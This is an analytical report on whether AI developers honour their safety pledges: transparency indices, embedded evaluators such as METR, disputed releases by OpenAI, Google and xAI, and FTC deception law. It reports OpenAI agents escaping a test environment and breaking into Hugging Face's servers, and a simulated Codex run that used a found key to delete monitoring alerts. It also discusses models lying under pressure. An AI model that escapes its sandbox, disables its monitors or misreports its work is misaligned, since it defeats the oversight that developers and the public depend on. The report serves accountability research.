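The researchers recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a pledge, on what they did about each commitment. This would help more than a better rubric, because if every signatory had to account for every promise, a blank entry would be evidence that the company had not acted on that promise.

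### Indices and comparisons

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose method Wang and colleagues adapted, is designed to measure disclosure, so it is reasonable for developers to score low when they withhold information. Each year it scores developers on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, its capabilities and risks, and how people use it. But a developer can score well by describing poor safeguards in detail, so the index does not measure whether the safeguards work.

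The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, which they called "moving the goalposts".

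Unlike a yes-or-no rubric, graders can take account of a weakened promise, but readers have to trust their judgment. Axios notes that several of the graders, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their model weights and leave customers to add safety controls. A sceptic could reasonably treat the grades as the considered opinion of one side of the debate, although readers can easily confirm the finding about pause commitments from Anthropic's own documents.

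The index also depends on disclosure, though less than the White House study does. The reviewers work largely from public policies, research and reporting, supplemented by a questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the questionnaire for an earlier edition, invites a company to "showcase additional information" about how it manages risk. Five of the nine companies completed the 2026 version. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and all three companies with failing grades were among these four. Careless companies may be less willing to fill in questionnaires, or the three may have lost marks for lack of information, and the grades don't distinguish between these explanations.

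METR compared twelve safety frameworks by recording which of nine elements each contains, without grading them. Eleven frameworks cover the security of model weights, and nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. This is a serious gap, because a test that doesn't do so can make a dangerous model look safe.

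METR's comparison of safety policies counts an element as present no matter how weakly the developer words it. For example, it lists xAI as having capability thresholds, although xAI says only that it "may utilize" them. The comparison dates from December 2025. It includes Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but it relies on a policy version that Anthropic replaced two months later.

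### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators must work inside a developer to learn what it does, as opposed to what it publishes. Until recently, outside testers often got only the finished model, shortly before release. But a model can do damage while the company is still using it internally, and much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs the model. Testing a finished model reveals little about either. Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument seems right.

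In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" and called on its rivals to do the same. He wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the private negotiations, who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that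 both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted by 8 October.

Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it removes secret details, and that evaluators can say so when the cuts are large. Stan adds that one contract Reuters saw lets evaluators publish confidential details without the developer's consent, so the terms evidently vary a good deal.

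Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive material, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

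OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope. The table compares the publication terms.

| Arrangement | Who publishes | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, assessment of November 2026 | METR | Redact any non-public information, though METR may disclose that it did so and whether the findings depended on it |
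| Firms new to Anthropic | The firm, once Anthropic has approved the report | Review and approve the report |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Each assessor | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

A developer that can only ask an assessor for a delay has less power than one with the right to impose it, but an assessor that hopes to keep its access may not feel free to refuse.

### What METR could and could not publish

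METR published its first big assessment under this kind of access on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, but used free AI tokens that Anthropic would normally charge for. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

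METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. The evaluators state that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

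This was a big change from earlier in the year. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made five redactions, and METR judged that publishing those passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. The subject matter probably explains much of the difference, since competitors would want data on how quickly a company improves its models. But the public would need the same data to judge the risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the developers had warned Reuters about this overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk.

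Readers know how much is missing only because METR had negotiated a right to tell them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Disclosing these gaps is better than publishing a report that only looks complete, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

There is some evidence that METR disagrees with Anthropic when it needs to. Anthropic published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers its August 2026 report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

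The disagreement was partly about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with what METR learned from the private version. Publicly, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

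A factor of two matters because Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research as a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The public sentence may well have been accurate, but it was more confident than the private one on a question that determines which of the company's rules apply. Scoring public documents would not have uncovered this difference, which is the best argument so far for giving outside evaluators internal access.

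### How independent the evaluators are

A month before Anthropic announced the arrangement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges wrote that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

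METR's disagreement over the threshold is some reason to doubt that friendship decides its findings. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but a government can compel a bank to admit its supervisors, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord is only a pledge. If Anthropic ended METR's access, the main consequence for the company would be embarrassment.

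### The OpenAI dismissals

An embedded evaluator still depends on employees to answer its questions and tell it where to look. This can be risky for the employees, as a dispute at OpenAI showed. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter denying that they had mishandled anything.

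ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that an investigation found the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details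 from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have had the job of talking to METR and still have told it something that a policy forbade. OpenAI has not identified the information or the policy, so outsiders have no good way to decide between the accounts.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may affect what evaluators learn. The researchers wrote that communications about their firing had left former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, employees will volunteer less, and METR can't report what they withhold the way it can report a company's redactions. OpenAI signed METR as an embedded assessor about six weeks later, which suggests that it did not object to METR having access as such, but its remaining staff still have to work out how much they can safely tell METR.

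## Releases said to breach the developer's own policy

Critics have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of releasing models in breach of their own safety policies. The Midas Project made most of the accusations. Gallagher wrote the main account of the cases against Google's Deep Think and xAI's coding model for the same group, so readers get the developers' replies in those two cases from the group that accused them.

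### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI rates its models in three areas, including cybersecurity. A model rates High in cybersecurity if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A High rating triggers several safeguards, some of them against misuse, meaning attacks by users. The disputed clause is about misalignment, meaning harm that the model causes by acting against its developer's wishes. It reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and applies to "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use by the company itself.

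OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post on X that Fortune (2026) quoted. In the system card, however, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this threshold, but could not rule it out and would treat the model as High. It said it was "activating" the required safeguards despite this doubt, and it described its protections against misuse at length. Its main protection against misalignment was a system that monitored staff's use of the model after the fact. OpenAI conceded that such monitoring does not prevent harm well enough for a safeguards report, in which it must show that its protections are sufficient.

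Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a High model without the misalignment safeguards, and had therefore broken its duty under SB 53 to follow its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called this "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

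OpenAI had addressed the issue in the system card before anyone accused it of a breach. It wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and might seem to cover every internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. It said it had meant the clause to apply only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A spokesperson later said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in substitute tests, and that internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

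### Which reading fits the framework

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The framework's table lists the risks at each threshold in one column and the safeguards in another. In the cybersecurity row, the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the risks column, where they introduce the danger that a model could get around OpenAI's sandboxes (sealed test environments) and monitoring. Misalignment safeguards are meant to address that danger, and OpenAI heads the safeguards column "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". A reader who considers the purpose of these safeguards could fairly conclude that a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need them.

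But OpenAI did not put that condition in the safeguards column. It did use that column to limit the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, so it could easily have added autonomy. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, where OpenAI proposes a misalignment safeguards report for any model that has this ability and a High rating in any area. The cybersecurity clause would add very little if it covered only the same combination.

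A third passage seems more damaging to OpenAI's case. The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. A model's inability to act alone is therefore one way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI would still have to write the report, give its evidence and assess the remaining risk. OpenAI later read the framework to mean that the same inability makes the report unnecessary.

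The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, but "not ambiguous" is slightly too strong, because the condition missing from the clause appears in the next column.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the exemption applies only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line work. The other evidence in the card is mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks for tens of hours. However, the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a hardened target, and the model solved none of the challenges when the security firm Irregular tested it on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage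 attacks.

One episode from the simulations is close to what the clause was about. The model had set off too many alarms to finish its attack. It found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. The model was not disobeying, since evading detection was part of the exercise, but it still disabled the system that was supposed to watch it.

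OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it assumed that the model was. It also had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy, but it assumed that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI gave no reason for not taking the same cautious approach to autonomy as it did to cybersecurity.

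OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Nobody outside the company had a say before the release. Afterwards, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have acted under SB 53, but his office told Fortune it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

### What followed at OpenAI

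The argument resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Johnston pointed out that these models had worked alone for days and asked, "so where are the safeguards now". OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. But it shows that within six months OpenAI had models that could escape its sandbox, the risk described beside the disputed clause.

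The attack also raised the question of whether the models had reached Critical, the rating above High. Under the framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the Hugging Face attack, but he accepted that "all severity levels" left room for dispute, because nobody knew whether the flaws included the most serious kind. It is also unclear whether the attack met the second test, partly because Hugging Face may not count as a well-defended target. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

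In September OpenAI gave its new GPT-6 Astra the Critical rating and released the model. This didn't necessarily breach the 2025 framework, which requires a halt to development only until OpenAI has itself specified suitable safeguards. The framework separately requires enough protection during development, but OpenAI also judges whether the protection is enough.

By then the Midas Project had a different complaint. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires as a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to placing every new model in one of three tiers for each risk. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6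 Astra give no tiers. OpenAI did assess these models under its older framework, but that framework has no rating for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just illustrated.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. These statements don't explain the missing tiers. OpenAI may have assigned them internally without publishing them, in which case it kept its promise to assess its models and the dispute is about disclosure. If it never assigned them, it broke a fairly clear promise.

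Bonta had meanwhile opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how securely it tested its models. It also cites OpenAI's claim that the company learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. If that claim is true, OpenAI's monitoring was even less useful than the after-the-fact system it had called inadequate in February.

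Bonta brought the case under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. It centres on the July attack, so a court could decide it without ruling on what the clause about GPT-5.3-Codex meant.

### Google and the two Gemini releases

Google's first dispute was about the late publication of a model card, the kind of public safety report it had promised the White House. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and did not publish the card until 16 April. Google said that the first release was "experimental" and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, and people need safety information when they start using a model, whatever the company calls the release.

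In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through safety checks, some by outside testers. Nobody had the power to settle the dispute, because the Seoul pledge was voluntary and the signatories were acting as individual politicians, not as a parliamentary committee that could demand documents. The model card had already been public for four months, so the letter could influence only later releases.

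The second dispute, in February 2026, was over whether Google had tested the right model. Gallagher quotes Google's safety framework, which calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for the update.

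A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that it had also run further safety evaluations, and that these had found the model safe enough to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the Deep Think update, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, and that for seven days the public was using a model whose evaluations nobody outside Google had seen.

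That inference is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it. They compare a special reasoning mode with an ordinary model, and some of the gain could come from letting the same model reason for longer. Google's obligation doesn't depend on which model produced the gain, because the quoted sentence is about performance and a rise of 53 percentage points is material either way. Google's second reply would satisfy that sentence if the extra evaluations covered the dangers in its framework, since the sentence calls for evaluations and doesn't mention publishing them. Its first reply is harder to defend, because Google would have had little reason to carry out more evaluations if the old ones had been sufficient.

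Google decided for itself whether the update counted as material. SB 53 was in force by then, so California could in principle have reviewed that decision, but Gallagher reports no official involvement, and the account ends with the new model card.

### xAI and the honesty limit

xAI's August 2025 policy set a 50% limit on lying, as measured by the MASK benchmark, which was one of the clearest rules in any safety framework. MASK tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise represents as true. One week after publishing the policy, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had scored 71.9% on MASK.

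xAI's justification, as Gallagher reports it, was that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. There is something to this. A programmer who wants a function repaired may care little how the model behaves in a conversation designed to tempt it into lying, and OpenAI similarly doubted that conversational tests said much about the real risks of GPT-5.3-Codex. But xAI had just adopted the limit, and if it had wanted to exempt coding models it could have written that into the policy. Gallagher adds that a coding agent, which takes actions by itself, may be more dangerous when it is dishonest than a chatbot is. An agent that falsely reports that its code passed the tests would be an everyday example.

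Nobody outside xAI could overrule the company. California had not yet enacted SB 53 at the time of the release, and the Seoul commitments, which had prompted xAI to write a policy, had no enforcement mechanism.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking. Gallagher gives its "honesty rate" as 49% and describes this as just below the threshold. Since the limit is on dishonesty, the description makes sense only if 49% is the share of lies. In that case the model complied by a single percentage point. It would be the one example here of a developer meeting a limit that it had previously missed, although a model that lies in almost half of such tests is not very reassuring.

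### OpenAI's promise of computing power

An older dispute did not involve a release, but it is a clear example of a developer not doing what it promised. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his researchers had sometimes been short of computing power. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune that, according to several people familiar with the team, it had never received anything close to 20%, and OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman replied to Leike's post that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do, but he did not say how much the team had received.

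Outsiders could not check the promise, even though it gave a specific figure, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 or whether it would spread the 20% evenly over the four years. OpenAI could even have argued in 2024 that it still had three years to keep the promise, though that would have been a poor defence once the team no longer existed.

### What the disputes turned on

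OpenAI's record supplies four disputes, Google's two and xAI's one.

| Case | Main issue | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, misalignment safeguards | Vague wording | The clause also requires long-range autonomy |
| Hugging Face attack, Critical threshold | Vague wording | No answer on the threshold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, late model card | Scope | The release was experimental |
| Deep Think, new evaluations | Scope | The older model's evaluations applied; later, extra ones had been done |
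| Grok Code Fast 1, honesty limit | Scope | The limit did not cover a coding model |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, risk tiers | Non-performance, or at least non-publication | The company complies with SB 53 |
| Superalignment, 20% of computing power | Non-performance | There was a lot more to do |

Arguments about scope were the most common, with three cases, while vague wording and non-performance had two each. The count is small, and some cases fit more than one category. Wording and scope are also hard to separate, because in both the developer accepts that it made a rule but denies that the rule covers the model. In four of the five wording and scope cases, the developer explained the exception only when it released the model or after someone complained, so a reader of the policy could not have known about it beforehand.

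More precise rules would be of limited help. xAI's limit was a single number on a public benchmark, so anyone could see that the model had missed it, but xAI still decided which models the number applied to. OpenAI's clause was much vaguer, and the result was the same. The precise rule did shorten the argument, since nobody had to debate what 50% meant.

Publicity alone seems to have changed little. After the Midas Project's February allegation, OpenAI made no visible concession beyond the clearer wording it had already promised in the system card. Google gave a fuller answer when the Midas Project pressed it, and its next model had a card at launch, perhaps partly because of the earlier complaints. xAI's later score could reflect criticism, ordinary training or luck.

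OpenAI made larger changes after its models attacked another company. It announced more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and additional monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing but, according to Bonta's complaint, it acknowledged more than 80 to investigators in response to subpoenas. In August the company also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Three weeks later, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the existing law.

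## When consumer-protection law makes a safety statement enforceable

A developer that breaks a voluntary safety promise may break the law if the promise misled its customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC has applied it to privacy policies, app descriptions and marketing copy that no law required a company to write. By early December 2026, the FTC had not brought a case over a leading AI developer's safety policy. The best guides to how such a case would go are the FTC's definition of deception, its privacy cases, and a few cases against smaller companies that sell AI products.

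### The deception test

The FTC (1983) explained in a letter to Congress what it must establish:

1. A company made a representation, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The FTC doesn't have to show that the claim misled anyone, or that the company intended to mislead. This makes Section 5 of the FTC Act more useful against broken promises than the law of fraud, where a company can answer that it intended to keep the promise when it made it. The FTC's examples of deception include "failure to perform promised services".

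The words of an express claim establish its meaning. For an implied claim, the FTC looks at the net impression of the whole advertisement rather than at each part separately. Listerine's label, for example, put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a mention of colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that this placement implied Listerine could prevent or cure colds.

An interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its safety clause ambiguous. That defence would be much weaker under Section 5 than in a public argument, if the people who read the clause count as consumers.

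The FTC also adjusts the test to the audience. It judges a claim aimed at terminally ill people by its effect on an ordinary member of that group, and a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know. It would therefore read a safety claim in an app for teenagers more strictly than the same claim in a technical report. Disclaimers help only if people are likely to notice and understand them, and fine print may not correct a misleading headline.

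Companies also need evidence for their claims. Under the FTC's substantiation doctrine, an objective claim implies that the company has a reasonable basis for it, so a claim without one is deceptive. This may be the most useful part of the test for AI safety, because a regulator would only have to prove that the developer lacked adequate grounds for calling a model safe. It would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, which may be impossible. In a case about Firestone tyres, the FTC wrote that it had required "scrupulous accuracy" in safety claims.

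Puffery is outside the test because ordinary consumers don't take it seriously, but this exception is narrower than it sounds. A company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" argued that the phrase was puffery and lost, because the phrase lent weight to its other exaggerated claims. Opinions are usually safe if the speaker honestly holds them and consumers understand their source and limits. But the FTC generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, and a developer knows more about its own model than anyone else does. A developer that says "We believe this model is safe to release" may therefore take on more legal risk than a shopkeeper who praises a product.

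Materiality is the easiest step when a claim is express or significantly involves health or safety, because the FTC presumes that both kinds of claim are material, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. However, the letter's examples are about products that might fail or harm their buyers, while many AI safety policies are about protecting people other than the buyers.

### How privacy promises became enforceable

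Privacy policies went through a similar stage about 25 years ago. The law required few American companies to publish one, but the FTC treated any policy a company published as a representation to customers. The FTC's *Unfairness & Deception*, a list of its early privacy cases, includes a January 2002 settlement with the drug company Eli Lilly, which had disclosed the email addresses of 669 people subscribed to a Prozac reminder service. In August 2002, Microsoft settled charges that it had made false security and privacy promises.

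The FTC's 2014 case against Snapchat concerned the app's main selling point, a promise that photos and videos would "disappear forever" (The Next Web, 2014). Other users could still access them. The FTC also alleged that Snapchat had misled people about its security, and that poor protection of one feature had let attackers compile a database of 4.6 million usernames and phone numbers. Under the FTC's final order, Snapchat must not misrepresent how far it protects users' information and must accept independent monitoring for 20 years.

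Such an order matters even when it comes without a fine, because violating it can lead to large penalties later. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and had then repeatedly allowed it to become public, for example by exposing friend lists that users had hidden. Facebook settled without a fine, under an order made final in 2012 that barred further misrepresentations and required the company to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated this order.

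The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first act of deception, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of an order. A developer's first settlement over a safety promise might cost it little or nothing, but it would probably put the developer under such an order, so later false statements about its safeguards could be very expensive.

### Changing a promise after people have relied on it

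Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, rented customers' personal information to marketers after promising in its privacy policy not to share it. On 20 June 2003 it posted a revised policy that allowed sharing. The FTC (2004) alleged in its complaint that Gateway did nothing else to alert consumers and kept renting information it had collected under the old policy, including information about children. The FTC called this its first case over a material change to a privacy policy. In reply to a comment, the FTC (2004) explained that the settlement required Gateway to get consumers' opt-in consent before applying a material change to information it already had.

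Twenty years later, in a February 2024 blog post, the FTC applied the same reasoning to AI. It noted that AI companies have strong incentives to train models on their users' data despite earlier privacy promises. The agency warned that it may be unfair or deceptive to loosen data practices and tell users only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms of service or privacy policy.

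This warning may be of only partial use to critics of quiet changes to safety policies. Some of those changes are "surreptitious", but "retroactive" fits less well. Gateway's customers had handed over information that they could not take back. Anthropic dropped a promise to notify a US government body about models that needed more than its basic safeguards, but its customers had given up nothing comparable in exchange for that promise. The new rule also applied to Anthropic's future conduct, as most safety commitments do.

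The Gateway theory would work better for a promise about something the user has already entrusted to the developer, such as the security of stored conversations. It might also help a business that signed a long contract because of a safety commitment that the developer then abandoned. Outside these situations, quietly revising a safety statement looks bad but may not deceive any customer.

### Cases about AI products

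The FTC has brought several cases against companies that oversold AI products. Three of them involved claims about how well the product worked.

| Company | Claim | Main terms of the order | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Its AI scanners detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | No misrepresentations about performance or testing; some schools may cancel contracts | None |
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text is "98 percent" accurate | No claims of effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence | None listed |
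| DoNotPay | Its chatbot is "the world's first robot lawyer" | No claims to perform like a real lawyer without sufficient evidence; notice to past subscribers | $193,000 |

The FTC's case against Evolv comes closest to being about safety. Evolv's scanners were in more than 800 schools, and the FTC alleged that in October 2022 one failed to detect a seven-inch knife that was then used in a stabbing. After school officials made the system more sensitive, its false alarm rate rose to 50%. Evolv's settlement in November 2024 let certain schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

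A second charge against Evolv is more relevant to AI developers. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, described it in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). Evolv had advertised a report by a sports-security centre as validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party". According to the complaint, Evolv did not disclose that it had helped design the experiment and had worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report.

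AI developers also cite outside testing, and sometimes control what testers can publish. If a developer removed a tester's bad results, forbade the tester to mention the removal and then advertised the report as independent, its conduct would be close to what the FTC alleged against Evolv. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much safer in this respect because METR has the right to disclose Anthropic's redactions.

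The Workado and DoNotPay cases concerned whether the companies had evidence for their claims. Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text, according to the FTC. The FTC says its final order requires Workado to have evidence when it makes a claim, keep that evidence, and file compliance reports for four years. The FTC (2025) alleged that DoNotPay had neither tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed at a human lawyer's level nor hired lawyers to check its work. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying this, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

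These cases lend some support to applying the substantiation requirement to AI, but all three companies settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning. In each case, the buyer had also paid for something that allegedly didn't work, whereas a developer that neglects its safeguards against bioweapons may still sell its customers a product that works well.

### The Rytr reversal

The FTC later withdrew an order from the same group of AI cases. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could generate customer reviews, and in December 2024 it accepted a ban on offering any service for generating reviews. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, its first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The plan had directed the agency to review past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

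The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explained that the original complaint had not described a violation. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a fake review written with Rytr, or that Rytr knew of one. The order quoted Ferguson's earlier dissent, which argued that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers, since someone might use their products to write a false advertisement.

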